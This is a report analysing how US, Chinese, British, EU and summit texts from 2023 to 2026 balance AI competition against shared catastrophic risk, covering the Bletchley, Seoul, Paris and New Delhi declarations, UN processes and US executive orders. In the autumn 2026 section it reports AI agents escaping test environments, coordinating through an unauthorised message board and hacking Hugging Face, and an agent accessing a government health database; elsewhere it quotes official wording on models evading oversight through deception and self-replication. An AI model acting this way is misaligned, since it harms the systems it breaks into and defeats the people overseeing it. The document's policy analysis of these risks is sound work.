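# How national AI strategies weigh competitive advantage against shared catastrophic risk, 2023 to 2026

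## What is being weighed, and in which documents?

A national AI strategy is an official text that sets out a government's aims for artificial intelligence (AI) and how it hopes to achieve them. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and the European Union have all issued such texts since 2023, and two aims recur in them. One is competitive advantage, an economic, military or political lead over other countries gained through AI. The other is protection against catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of vital systems or a permanent loss of human control. Officials associate this risk mostly with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

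Competition appears in these documents earlier than catastrophic risk. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) examines the strategies that China, the United States, France and Germany published between 2016 and 2020, and finds largely the same argument in all four countries. AI was inevitable and would disrupt society, and other countries were competing for it, so national leaders had to act. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), which warns of AI's "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included both China and the United States.

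### Why the two aims can conflict

A government can fund both data centres and safety research from the same budget, and the two aims are often compatible. They conflict when precaution slows development, for instance when a developer must hold back a model until testers have finished with it, or when two rivals would both have to accept a limit. A country keeps most of what it gains by moving faster, but the risk of catastrophe is shared, meaning that the harm would fall on many countries, whichever one caused it.

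Economists call harm to people who had no part in a decision an externality. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists cross-border externalities among the problems that countries can hardly solve alone, but adds that coordination has drawbacks, such as slow negotiations and less room for national experiment. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one anonymous respondent described the incentives of AI companies as "privatized profits but socialized harms". Similarly, a state can keep the gains from its AI development while other states share the harms.

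Suppose that moving faster brings a country a gain of 100 and adds a 1% chance of a worldwide loss of 50,000. The world's expected loss (the size of the loss times its probability) is 500. The country bears only a tenth of that, or 50, which is less than its gain of 100, so it goes ahead. The world is then worse off by an expected 400, even though the government judged the odds correctly and acted in its own citizens' interest.

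If the country's own loss in the catastrophe were 15,000 instead of 5,000, its expected loss would be 150 against the same gain of 100, and it should stop for its own sake even if it cares nothing for foreigners. The expected loss equals the gain when the country's own loss is 10,000. Above that, selfishness alone no longer explains why a government would go ahead.

For the worst catastrophes, the benefits to a country's own citizens could plausibly justify the cost of prevention. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley applied the methods that US agencies use for road safety to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They assumed that the package would, over a decade, cut the chance of an event killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives in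 expectation. At $7 million a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, and with heavy discounting for the delay, the benefit comes to $646 billion. The package would cost less than $400 billion. About four fifths of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the measures would be worth their cost even without counting the benefits to foreigners or future generations.

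Shulman and Thornley also describe a case similar to the first version of the example. If the same reduction in risk cost $1 trillion, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worth buying for a group of countries that shared the cost.

The tenth of a percentage point is their judgement, which they illustrate but do not measure. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost, and that money would go to research and governance work. The figure does not include what a country would lose by giving up a lead, which is what governments worry about. The calculation supports the view that a large country has a very big stake of its own in avoiding catastrophe, but it does not settle how much competitive advantage the country should trade away.

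If the stake is that big, there must be a further reason why governments neglect the risk, and disbelief is an obvious candidate. In the example, officials who put the added chance at 0.5% when it is 1% count 75 instead of 150, and go ahead. These errors do not average out across countries because, as Shulman and Thornley point out, the actors who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to proceed. The most optimistic government may therefore set the pace for everyone.

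The disbelief can take different forms. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion by what people expect of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Adherents of the "replacement" doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the economy or the balance of power, so they see no such catastrophe to weigh. Adherents of the "dominance" doctrine expect the first country to build superintelligence to control it and overpower everyone else. Only adherents of the "extinction" doctrine expect people to lose control of it. Many experts hedge between these views, and officials presumably do too. But a minister who holds the dominance view has reason to hurry, both because they expect their country to be able to control superintelligence and because they fear another country will build it first.

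The other candidate is the fear of a rival getting there first. Suppose the country in the example expects to lose 100 if that happens. Moving faster is now worth 200, more than the expected loss of 150. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a future race could reason this way and tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control, if they see lagging behind a rival as unacceptable.

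Theorists disagree about whether a severe enough potential catastrophe would stop the race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a failure by either side ruins both. Because ruin lowers the leader's and the follower's payoffs equally, it cancels out when a player compares leading with following, and the players race for the prize however terrible the catastrophe is. By contrast, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to race, at a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. When both believe that losing control would be bad enough compared with the value of winning, each prefers to pause out of self-interest alone. When they believe it would be less bad, they may race although both expect ruin, or each may be willing to pause only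 if it trusts the other to do so.

Much of the disagreement is about whether one country's restraint lowers the danger. Tan assumes that a race is already under way and that the rival will deploy regardless. Roussel and colleagues assume that one state's pause can lower the danger, and that the loser of the race can keep something. Which assumption fits Washington and Beijing is an empirical question that can't be settled from either model. In both models, the size of the danger alone does not predict what governments will do. In Roussel and colleagues' model, what governments do depends on how much they think they stand to lose, which is one reason to read their documents closely.

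### Loss of control and misuse

In official texts, "risk" can refer to either misuse or loss of control. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example in a cyberattack or to make a biological weapon. Loss of control means people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The Bletchley Declaration distinguishes the two, referring to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". Later documents often address only misuse.

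The omission matters because misuse and loss of control have different implications for a government that wants to lead in AI. Misuse is usually committed by someone else, so a government can guard its models against theft, restrict access to them and prosecute hackers while it builds as fast as it can. It may even see a lead over its adversaries as part of the defence. Loss of control, however, begins with the developer's own system. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a state that lost control of a system stronger than national militaries would be in extreme danger itself, along with the rest of humanity. It also argues that racing makes loss of control more likely by drawing money and people away from research on how to prevent it.

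A government that writes only about misuse can describe grave dangers at length without addressing whether to slow AI development. Misuse still concerns other countries, because a pathogen designed with the help of AI would cross borders as easily as any other.

### Kinds of document and their force

A statement about catastrophe means something different in a law than in a communiqué, because the two differ in who can enforce them and who is meant to read them.

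In a joint declaration, several governments publicly state a common position. Such texts normally create no legal duties, and their wording gives governments wide discretion over how to act. The countries at Bletchley, for example, "resolve" to cooperate and to act "as appropriate", with due regard to national circumstances. A declaration is good evidence of what governments were willing to say together, but weaker evidence of what they would do.

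A government writes its AI strategy mainly for domestic agencies, companies and investors, but foreign governments read it too. Bareis and Katzenbach call such a strategy a "hybrid of policy and discourse" because it describes a future and also allocates money and announces rules. The next government can rewrite or drop it.

An executive order is a directive from the US president to federal agencies. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), it has the force of law only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. A later president can generally revoke it, and Congress can nullify an order that rests on delegated power. Presidential memoranda work in much the same way.

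A statute binds companies and citizens as well as officials, and a government needs the legislature to repeal it. The European Union's AI Act is in this category. It is a regulation, the type of EU law that applies directly in every member state.

A readout is a government's own summary of a meeting, and each side writes its own. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, the American fact sheet named rare earths and the main Chinese readout did not. The same thing happened with AI in September. The White House announced that President Trump and President Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry went no further than to attach importance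 to the American term and respect it, in the account of CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). A reader who had only one of the two summaries would misjudge how much the leaders had agreed. (US agencies have since used "Super Intelligence" for all AI, which is far wider than the researchers' sense of the word.)

The main texts, in order of date:

- October 2023: Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement of its position to other countries.
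- 30 October 2023: Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, United States. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
- 1–2 November 2023: Bletchley Declaration.
- 21 May 2024: the Australian Government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the European Union. China is not among them.
- 1 August 2024: the EU's AI Act enters into force.
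- 13 January 2025: AI Opportunities Action Plan, a strategy of the United Kingdom.
- 23 January 2025: Executive Order 14179 on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.
- 9 April 2025: AI Continent Action Plan, a strategy of the European Commission.
- July 2025: AI Action Plan, the US strategy, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) later placed under the heading of "American AI dominance".
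- July 2025: Global AI Governance Action Plan, China.
- December 2025: an executive order on federal preemption of state AI laws, one of several that Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* (2026) traces.
- 2 June 2026: Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
- September 2026: the American and Chinese accounts of a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported.

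### Four questions for every text

Since these documents differ so much in form, it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. Which loss do the drafters fear most? Falling behind a rival is a loss too, and in many strategies it is the one with the most pages. Where the drafters do write about danger, the next thing to find out is whether they mean misuse, loss of control or both. In Executive Order 14409 the fear is of cyberattacks, and loss of control does not come up.

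2. Who would suffer it? The countries at Bletchley called many of the risks "inherently international in nature". A government may instead describe a threat only to its own networks, companies or citizens, and then it has given itself no reason to count the other nine tenths of the loss.

3. Which aim gives way when the two conflict? The answer tends to sit in the exceptions and provisos, well away from the preamble. In the June 2026 order it is a clause ruling out any reading of the section on frontier models that would authorise mandatory licensing.

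4. What does the government order, fund or forbid? These are the operative measures, as opposed to statements of aims, and they deserve the most weight because stated aims are cheap. Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries* compares the problem to buying a used car from someone who praises its reliability and refuses a warranty. Some countries in that analysis declared that they would use AI for public services, but little in their circumstances supported the claim. Operative measures need checking as well. An order may depend on money that Congress has yet to provide, and a framework may be voluntary for the companies it concerns. Still, a ban or a budget line costs a government something, and a sentence about humanity's shared future usually does not.

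## What have governments declared together about catastrophic AI risk?

Between November 2023 and February 2026, governments held four AI summits, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and published a joint text at each. The number of signatories grew from 29 to 89, but the later texts contained less about catastrophic risk. Ministers at Seoul described it in more detail than anyone had at Bletchley. The Paris statement then barely mentioned it, and the New Delhi declaration left it out. Governments raised it again in September 2026, at the United Nations and in a smaller coalition of countries.

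### Bletchley, November 2023

The Bletchley Declaration discusses AI's benefits and everyday harms for three paragraphs before it turns to catastrophic risk. It places the gravest danger in frontier models and links loss of control to "alignment with human intent", the effort to make an AI system pursue what people actually want. It attributes the danger to the fact that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict. It expresses the most concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

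The 2023 Bletchley Declaration, as published by the UK Government, uses the word "catastrophic" once. The countries that endorsed it include China, the United States, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, but not Russia. New Zealand joined a year later.

The Bletchley Declaration makes the case for acting together in one sentence: many of the risks are international, "and so are best addressed through international cooperation". It does not discuss what might make cooperation hard, and neither it nor any of the later summit texts mentions rivalry between countries.

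The signatories' agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies". They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier safety. The agenda does not oblige any country to slow down, inspect or stop anything. Where precaution might conflict with progress, the signatories asked countries to consider the importance of "a pro-innovation and proportionate governance and regulatory approach". They gave developers "a particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans.

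On the summit's second day, a smaller group discussed how governments and developers should work together on testing models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement by the chair of the meeting, lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China had joined in the warning but was not in this group, so even at the high point of agreement it had no part in the most practical part of the response.

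### Seoul, May 2024

Leaders representing the same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration six months later. Its text is milder than Bletchley's. The leaders described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" and did not mention catastrophe or losing control of AI, but they recognised that "all states will be affected by the benefits and risks of AI". They also promised to protect "democratic values", which suggests that the text was not written for China to sign.

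A second text, from the following day, has stronger wording. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed it. They represented the Bletchley group without Brazil, China and Ireland, plus Mexico and New Zealand. The reason for China's absence is not clear from the lists of signatories.

The ministers at Seoul wrote of "severe" risks where the Bletchley signatories had written "catastrophic", but they were much more specific about what could go wrong. On misuse, they described a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop or acquire chemical or biological weapons. On loss of control, the Bletchley signatories had written of "issues of control", which could have covered almost any malfunction. The ministers described behaviour that a tester could look for, in models able or inclined to evade human oversight, whether by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying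 and adapting themselves without permission.

In the ministerial statement, as published by the Australian Government, the signatories also said they would work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone took steps to reduce them. They hoped to develop proposals before the next summit, in France. No other summit text came as close to setting a limit on AI development. But the ministers did not say what should happen to a model that crossed a threshold, or who would decide whether it had.

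The leaders backed cooperation among AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In an annex to their declaration, they said they aimed to build an international network for the science of AI safety. They listed what its members might share, including evaluations, reports of safety incidents and information about models' capabilities, but qualified nearly every item with "may" or "where appropriate".

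### Paris, February 2025

The French hosts renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened its subject. The summit's statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with a list of its signatories, sets out six priorities: access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation, jobs, environmental sustainability and international governance. Its measures include a platform for public-interest AI projects, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on the job market.

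The statement covers safety in a short paragraph near the end. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and said they would "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", the only risk they named. They did not mention weapons, loss of control, frontier models, or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

Fifty-eight countries signed, including China, which had returned as a signatory, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States, home to most of the leading Western developers, and the United Kingdom, which hosted the first summit, refused to sign, ThePrint reported.

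The British and American governments seem to have had nearly opposite complaints about the statement. A British government spokesperson said at the time that it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security. The American position is clearest from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit on 11 February. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that building power plants and chip factories would win the AI future, while hand-wringing about safety would not. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, criticised European rules on technology companies, and cautioned other governments against AI partnerships with authoritarian states. He did allow that not all safety concerns would be dropped.

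Vance treated AI's future as a race to win, and the losses he dwelt on were overregulation and dependence on hostile suppliers. The statement contained no warnings about catastrophe, so the refusal to sign it should not be read simply as a rejection of such warnings. His speech did not list reasons for refusing, but judging by what he said, the obstacle was probably the statement's language on inclusive governance, sustainability and international coordination.

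### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Its organisers wanted to emphasise development. *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (The Week, 2026) reports that earlier summits had put significant weight on frontier risks and guardrails, and that India turned the focus to economic growth and social inclusion.

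The declaration has sections on access to AI resources, growth, security, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in it. The closest thing to a warning is the clause "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". "Security" here plausibly covers protecting AI systems from attackers, and perhaps some misuse, but it is a stretch to include loss of control. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, applied to a charter, several platforms and various sets of principles, most of which the signatories only "take note of".

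The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. The endorsers include the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. The declaration is the only summit text since Bletchley that both the United States and China accepted.

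The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft sent to EU delegations on 10 February, more than a week before the leaders met. Its security section already has the final wording, so negotiators do not appear to have traded away a warning in the final hours. Earlier drafts may have been stronger.

The central wording of each text on risk, or on what took its place, shows the change:

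| Text | Who signed | Key wording | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the US | "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" | Named, with both misuse and loss of control |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | safety, innovation and inclusivity are "interrelated goals" | Not named |
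| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US but not China | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | Named as "severe risks", with both misuse and loss of control |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the US or UK | "We will keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" | Absent |
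| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund, including China, the US and the UK | "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" | Absent |

### The United Nations

The UN has run its own process alongside the summits, focused mainly on development from the start. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution led by the United States on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. In July it adopted one led by China on helping countries build AI capacity. Neither resolution is about catastrophe, and both passed by consensus, without either country calling for a vote on the other's text. The leaders at Seoul credited the American resolution with having "solidified the global understanding on the need for safeguards".

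That September, at the Summit of the Future, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital technology in which they committed to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue about governing it. The signatories in Paris repeated the pledge, and the General Assembly carried it out in August 2025 through a resolution, again adopted by consensus. The stated purpose, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, was to promote sustainable development and bridge digital divides.

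The emphasis on development reflects the fact that most countries do not build frontier models and have no lead to protect, so they fear exclusion. "We must prevent a world of AI 'haves' and 'have-nots'," UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Paris summit, in remarks published by the United Nations. For these governments, access to AI competes with both of the aims that the great powers weigh, competitive advantage and reducing shared catastrophic risk. Because there are so many of these governments, access tends to dominate any text that needs everyone's agreement.

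Consensus broke down over the panel's members in February 2026, when the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 experts Guterres had recommended, as the United Nations recorded. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States had asked for the vote and objected strongly to the panel's creation, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, although it had let the founding resolution pass six months earlier. Its allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration the same month.

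A panel of experts released the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July, warning that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that science could not currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause "catastrophic harm", either on its own or through malicious users (Business Standard, 2026). He also addressed the rivalry that the summit texts leave out, saying that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests are largely dictating the speed and direction" of AI development (ITU, *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*).

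The panel also described a dilemma for policymakers, who need scientific evidence to govern AI but may find it is too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Its co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's work, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

### The Geneva Dialogue

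Delegations from 163 countries discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. One of the Dialogue's four themes was safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In the more than 1,500 written submissions received beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Tanner and colleagues report that most other groups put safety first.

A White House adviser represented the United States and spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom, the closest any reported statement came to the problem of rivals cutting corners. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the blog of the European Journal of International Law, found that many participants wanted some coordination of regulation but said very little about where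 governments might work to keep AI from threatening peace or security. They did not agree on human rights either. The EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked them, while the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention them. Agreement looked most likely on access to AI.

The meeting produced no declaration. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They saw four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

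- AI holds promise for development, provided countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build real capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can benefit, and closing them takes sustained investment.
- Governments must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

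Catastrophic risk is not among the four. On that subject, the Dialogue's first session achieved less than Bletchley, though it had almost six times as many countries and much more evidence available. The comparison may be unfair, since the first session had to establish that the format worked at all. The second session will be held in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) expects the Dialogue's co-chairs to work towards common understandings on priority areas. That may be their last chance, because the General Assembly has so far mandated only that one further session, although the panel's members serve until 2029.

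### The return of the subject in autumn 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident gave heads of government a concrete example to discuss when they met in New York that September, and the UN's scientific panel described it just as the General Assembly opened. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of the 194 statements in the general debate mentioned AI. Four years earlier, five delegations had raised it. Secretary-General António Guterres had just named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

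The leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported on 22 September in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. This went further than any of the summit texts. At Seoul, ministers only recognised their role in "promoting credible external evaluations". Like the declarations, the call is not binding, but it shows developers and other governments what the signatories would accept, and it would constrain companies if it were adopted.

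A day later the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the potential loss of human control. France, which presided, argued that AI was making dangerous expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. This argument about misuse brought the subject within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

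Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Vance had also resisted international authority over AI development in Paris, where the joint text was about inclusion and sustainability, so the American objection persisted when the topic changed to catastrophic risk.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against an unrestrained race to superintelligence, thought the new statements inadequate for a different reason. In *Statement*, written for the institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions.

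In November France gathered signatures for another text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Companies signed this one as well as governments. Canada joined other countries and the developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories call the opportunities and risks of frontier models "inherently global", which echoes Bletchley, and add that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. But they introduce these risks in a passage about laying "the necessary foundations for safe adoption", and they open with AI's contribution to economic, scientific and social progress "for our nations", as worded in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Safety appears there largely as a condition for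 using AI more widely, whereas at Bletchley it was closer to a subject of its own.

### Did the summits achieve anything?

A sceptic would say that governments gathered long lists of signatures by keeping the wording vague. When every government must agree to a text, the least willing one can veto any sentence, so the only warnings left are those no government objects to. The New Delhi declaration fits this description well, since it had the most signatories of the four and the least content about danger. The Center on International Cooperation sees the same tension in the UN Dialogue, where universal membership gives the process its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on anything beyond what every member already accepts.

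The number of signatories can't fully explain how strong the warnings were, because larger groups sometimes wrote stronger ones. The ten like-minded countries and the EU whose leaders met at Seoul wrote no warning, while the much larger group at Bletchley, which included China, used the word "catastrophic". The ministers at Seoul also outnumbered their leaders and were far more explicit. The host's priorities seem to have mattered at least as much as the number of signatories. Britain called its meeting an AI Safety Summit and got a text about safety, while France and India put "action" and "impact" in the titles of theirs and got texts focused on those themes.

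The stronger defence of the summits is that they produced results that outlasted the wording of their declarations. After Bletchley, a British minister told Parliament about two of these results, the new AI Safety Institute and a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio. That report became the International AI Safety Report. The Seoul leaders added a plan for a network of institutes.

Some of this would probably have happened anyway. Britain did not need a declaration to launch its institute, which it did in the run-up to the summit. The plan for a network came from the small group at Seoul, so it shows what like-minded countries can do but is not a reason to seek many signatories.

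The *International AI Safety Report* is the best evidence for the broad approach, because other governments could more easily have dismissed a report from a single government or bloc. The countries at Bletchley commissioned it together, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition. More than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over its content, according to the page presenting that edition.

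It is less clear whether the International AI Safety Report changes what governments do. Its 2026 edition, published on 3 February, was meant to inform the discussions in New Delhi, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A week later the draft declaration did not mention risk, and the final version did not refer to the report. However, Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion in July 2026 whose participants saw views on AI risks converging across international forums, partly because the safety report and the UN panel's report covered a shared set of issues. These are the impressions of people who work on AI governance and attend such meetings, so they deserve only modest weight. The events of September don't settle the question either. The UN panel helped by documenting the escaped agents, but even without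 a scientific brief, an AI system that hacks a well-known company would presumably have got world leaders' attention.

Another reason to doubt that the declarations were empty is that governments sometimes refused to sign them. If signing had no consequences, the United States and Britain could have signed in Paris and avoided the headlines, and Washington would have had no need to force a vote it was certain to lose on the UN panel. The United States does not avoid joint declarations in general. In June 2026 it signed a statement with 34 other countries on a pro-growth approach to AI. Its officials evidently think such texts can create expectations or build up institutions, and they decide which ones to sign accordingly.

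Shared reports and testing institutes can help persuade officials who doubt or underestimate the danger, but they do much less to address the fear that a rival will develop powerful AI first. To ease that fear, governments would have to accept limits and be able to check that others were keeping to them. None of the four summit texts includes limits or a way to check compliance. Such an agreement would depend less on the number of signatories than on whether the United States and China signed. According to the UN panel, they hold roughly 75% and 15%, respectively, of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

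## How did US policy change between October 2023 and spring 2026?

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so the US government's demands on American developers probably matter more for the shared risk than the joint declarations do. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and by March 2026 the White House was asking Congress to override the states' AI laws. Both administrations worried about foreign rivals, but the reporting duty disappeared, along with the explicit concern that an American model might escape human control.

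### Executive Order 14110, October 2023

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), two days before the Bletchley summit. The order begins with AI's "extraordinary potential for both promise and peril". The perils on its first page are mostly everyday ones, such as fraud, discrimination, disinformation and lost jobs, with national security listed last.

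Biden's order described the gravest dangers in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered any large general-purpose model that performed well, or could easily be made to, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users away from its dangerous abilities. The order gave three examples of danger: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading "human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Ministers at Seoul used similar words about loss of control seven months later.

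Biden attached a legal duty to this definition. Using the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence, he told the Commerce Department to require companies developing such models to report:

- current and planned training runs, and how the company protected them from sophisticated attackers
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the thing a thief would want to copy), and how the company guarded them
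- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about them.

Before official guidance on testing existed, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run for certain dangers, including a model's ability to help with biological weapons or to replicate itself.

Until Commerce chose other criteria, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousandth of the general figure, which suggests that the drafters took biological misuse seriously. Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power, starting at a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that rate would take about eleven and a half days to reach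 10^26 operations. Real clusters run below their maximum, but officials would have known where someone could train a reportable model within weeks or months.

A company that found its model could help someone make a biological weapon had to report the finding and describe its countermeasures, but the order's section on frontier models gave officials no power to stop the company from training or releasing the model. Biden wanted an approach that "addresses AI's risks without unduly reducing its benefits". When precaution and speed conflicted, companies lost some secrecy, some staff time and perhaps a few weeks. The requirements were mandatory and went further than any summit text.

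Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI already included competitive aims. He wrote that rapid progress in AI "compels the United States to lead in this moment", and wanted the world's AI talent to come to America "not just to study, but to stay". He also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks.

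However, Biden defined leadership to include building safeguards and promoting them abroad. The government would seek to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors". That phrase is the order's clearest acknowledgement that rivals share an interest in safety. The reporting duty has a narrower basis, because it relies on a definition that concerns risks to America's own security, economy and public health.

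### The National Security Memorandum, October 2024

A year later Biden gave the rivalry much more attention. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Order 14110 had called for, warns that a government too slow to use AI "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". It says those competitors were "working hard to catch up" and might soon spend sums that American developers could not match without the right government policies. *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* (Castro, 2024) took the memorandum as evidence that the Biden administration was serious about the threat of losing the global AI race.

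The memorandum presents leadership and safety as a single goal. The first of its three objectives is to "lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". It also argues that giving up the technological edge would erode safety and human rights worldwide, and that American leadership helps like-minded countries work together to reduce the risks of misuse and accidents. On this view, falling behind is a safety risk, so the two aims rarely conflict. The memorandum gives no evidence for that claim and does not consider whether trying to stay ahead could make accidents more likely.

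To protect the US lead in AI, Biden made it easier for foreign AI experts to work in the United States and called recruiting them a national security priority. He told officials to speed up permits for data centres and their power supply, and told intelligence agencies to find the points in the AI supply chain that foreign actors could disrupt.

The AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was also to try to test at least two frontier models before release. Testers would check whether a model could aid cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the development of other models able to do these things. The last two abilities are close to loss of control. The National Security Agency would develop classified tests for cyber threats, and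 the Department of Energy would develop them for nuclear and radiological threats.

The memorandum added expertise to the reporting duty but placed no new obligations on developers. All of the institute's testing was voluntary for them, and the instruction to test two models was "subject to private sector cooperation".

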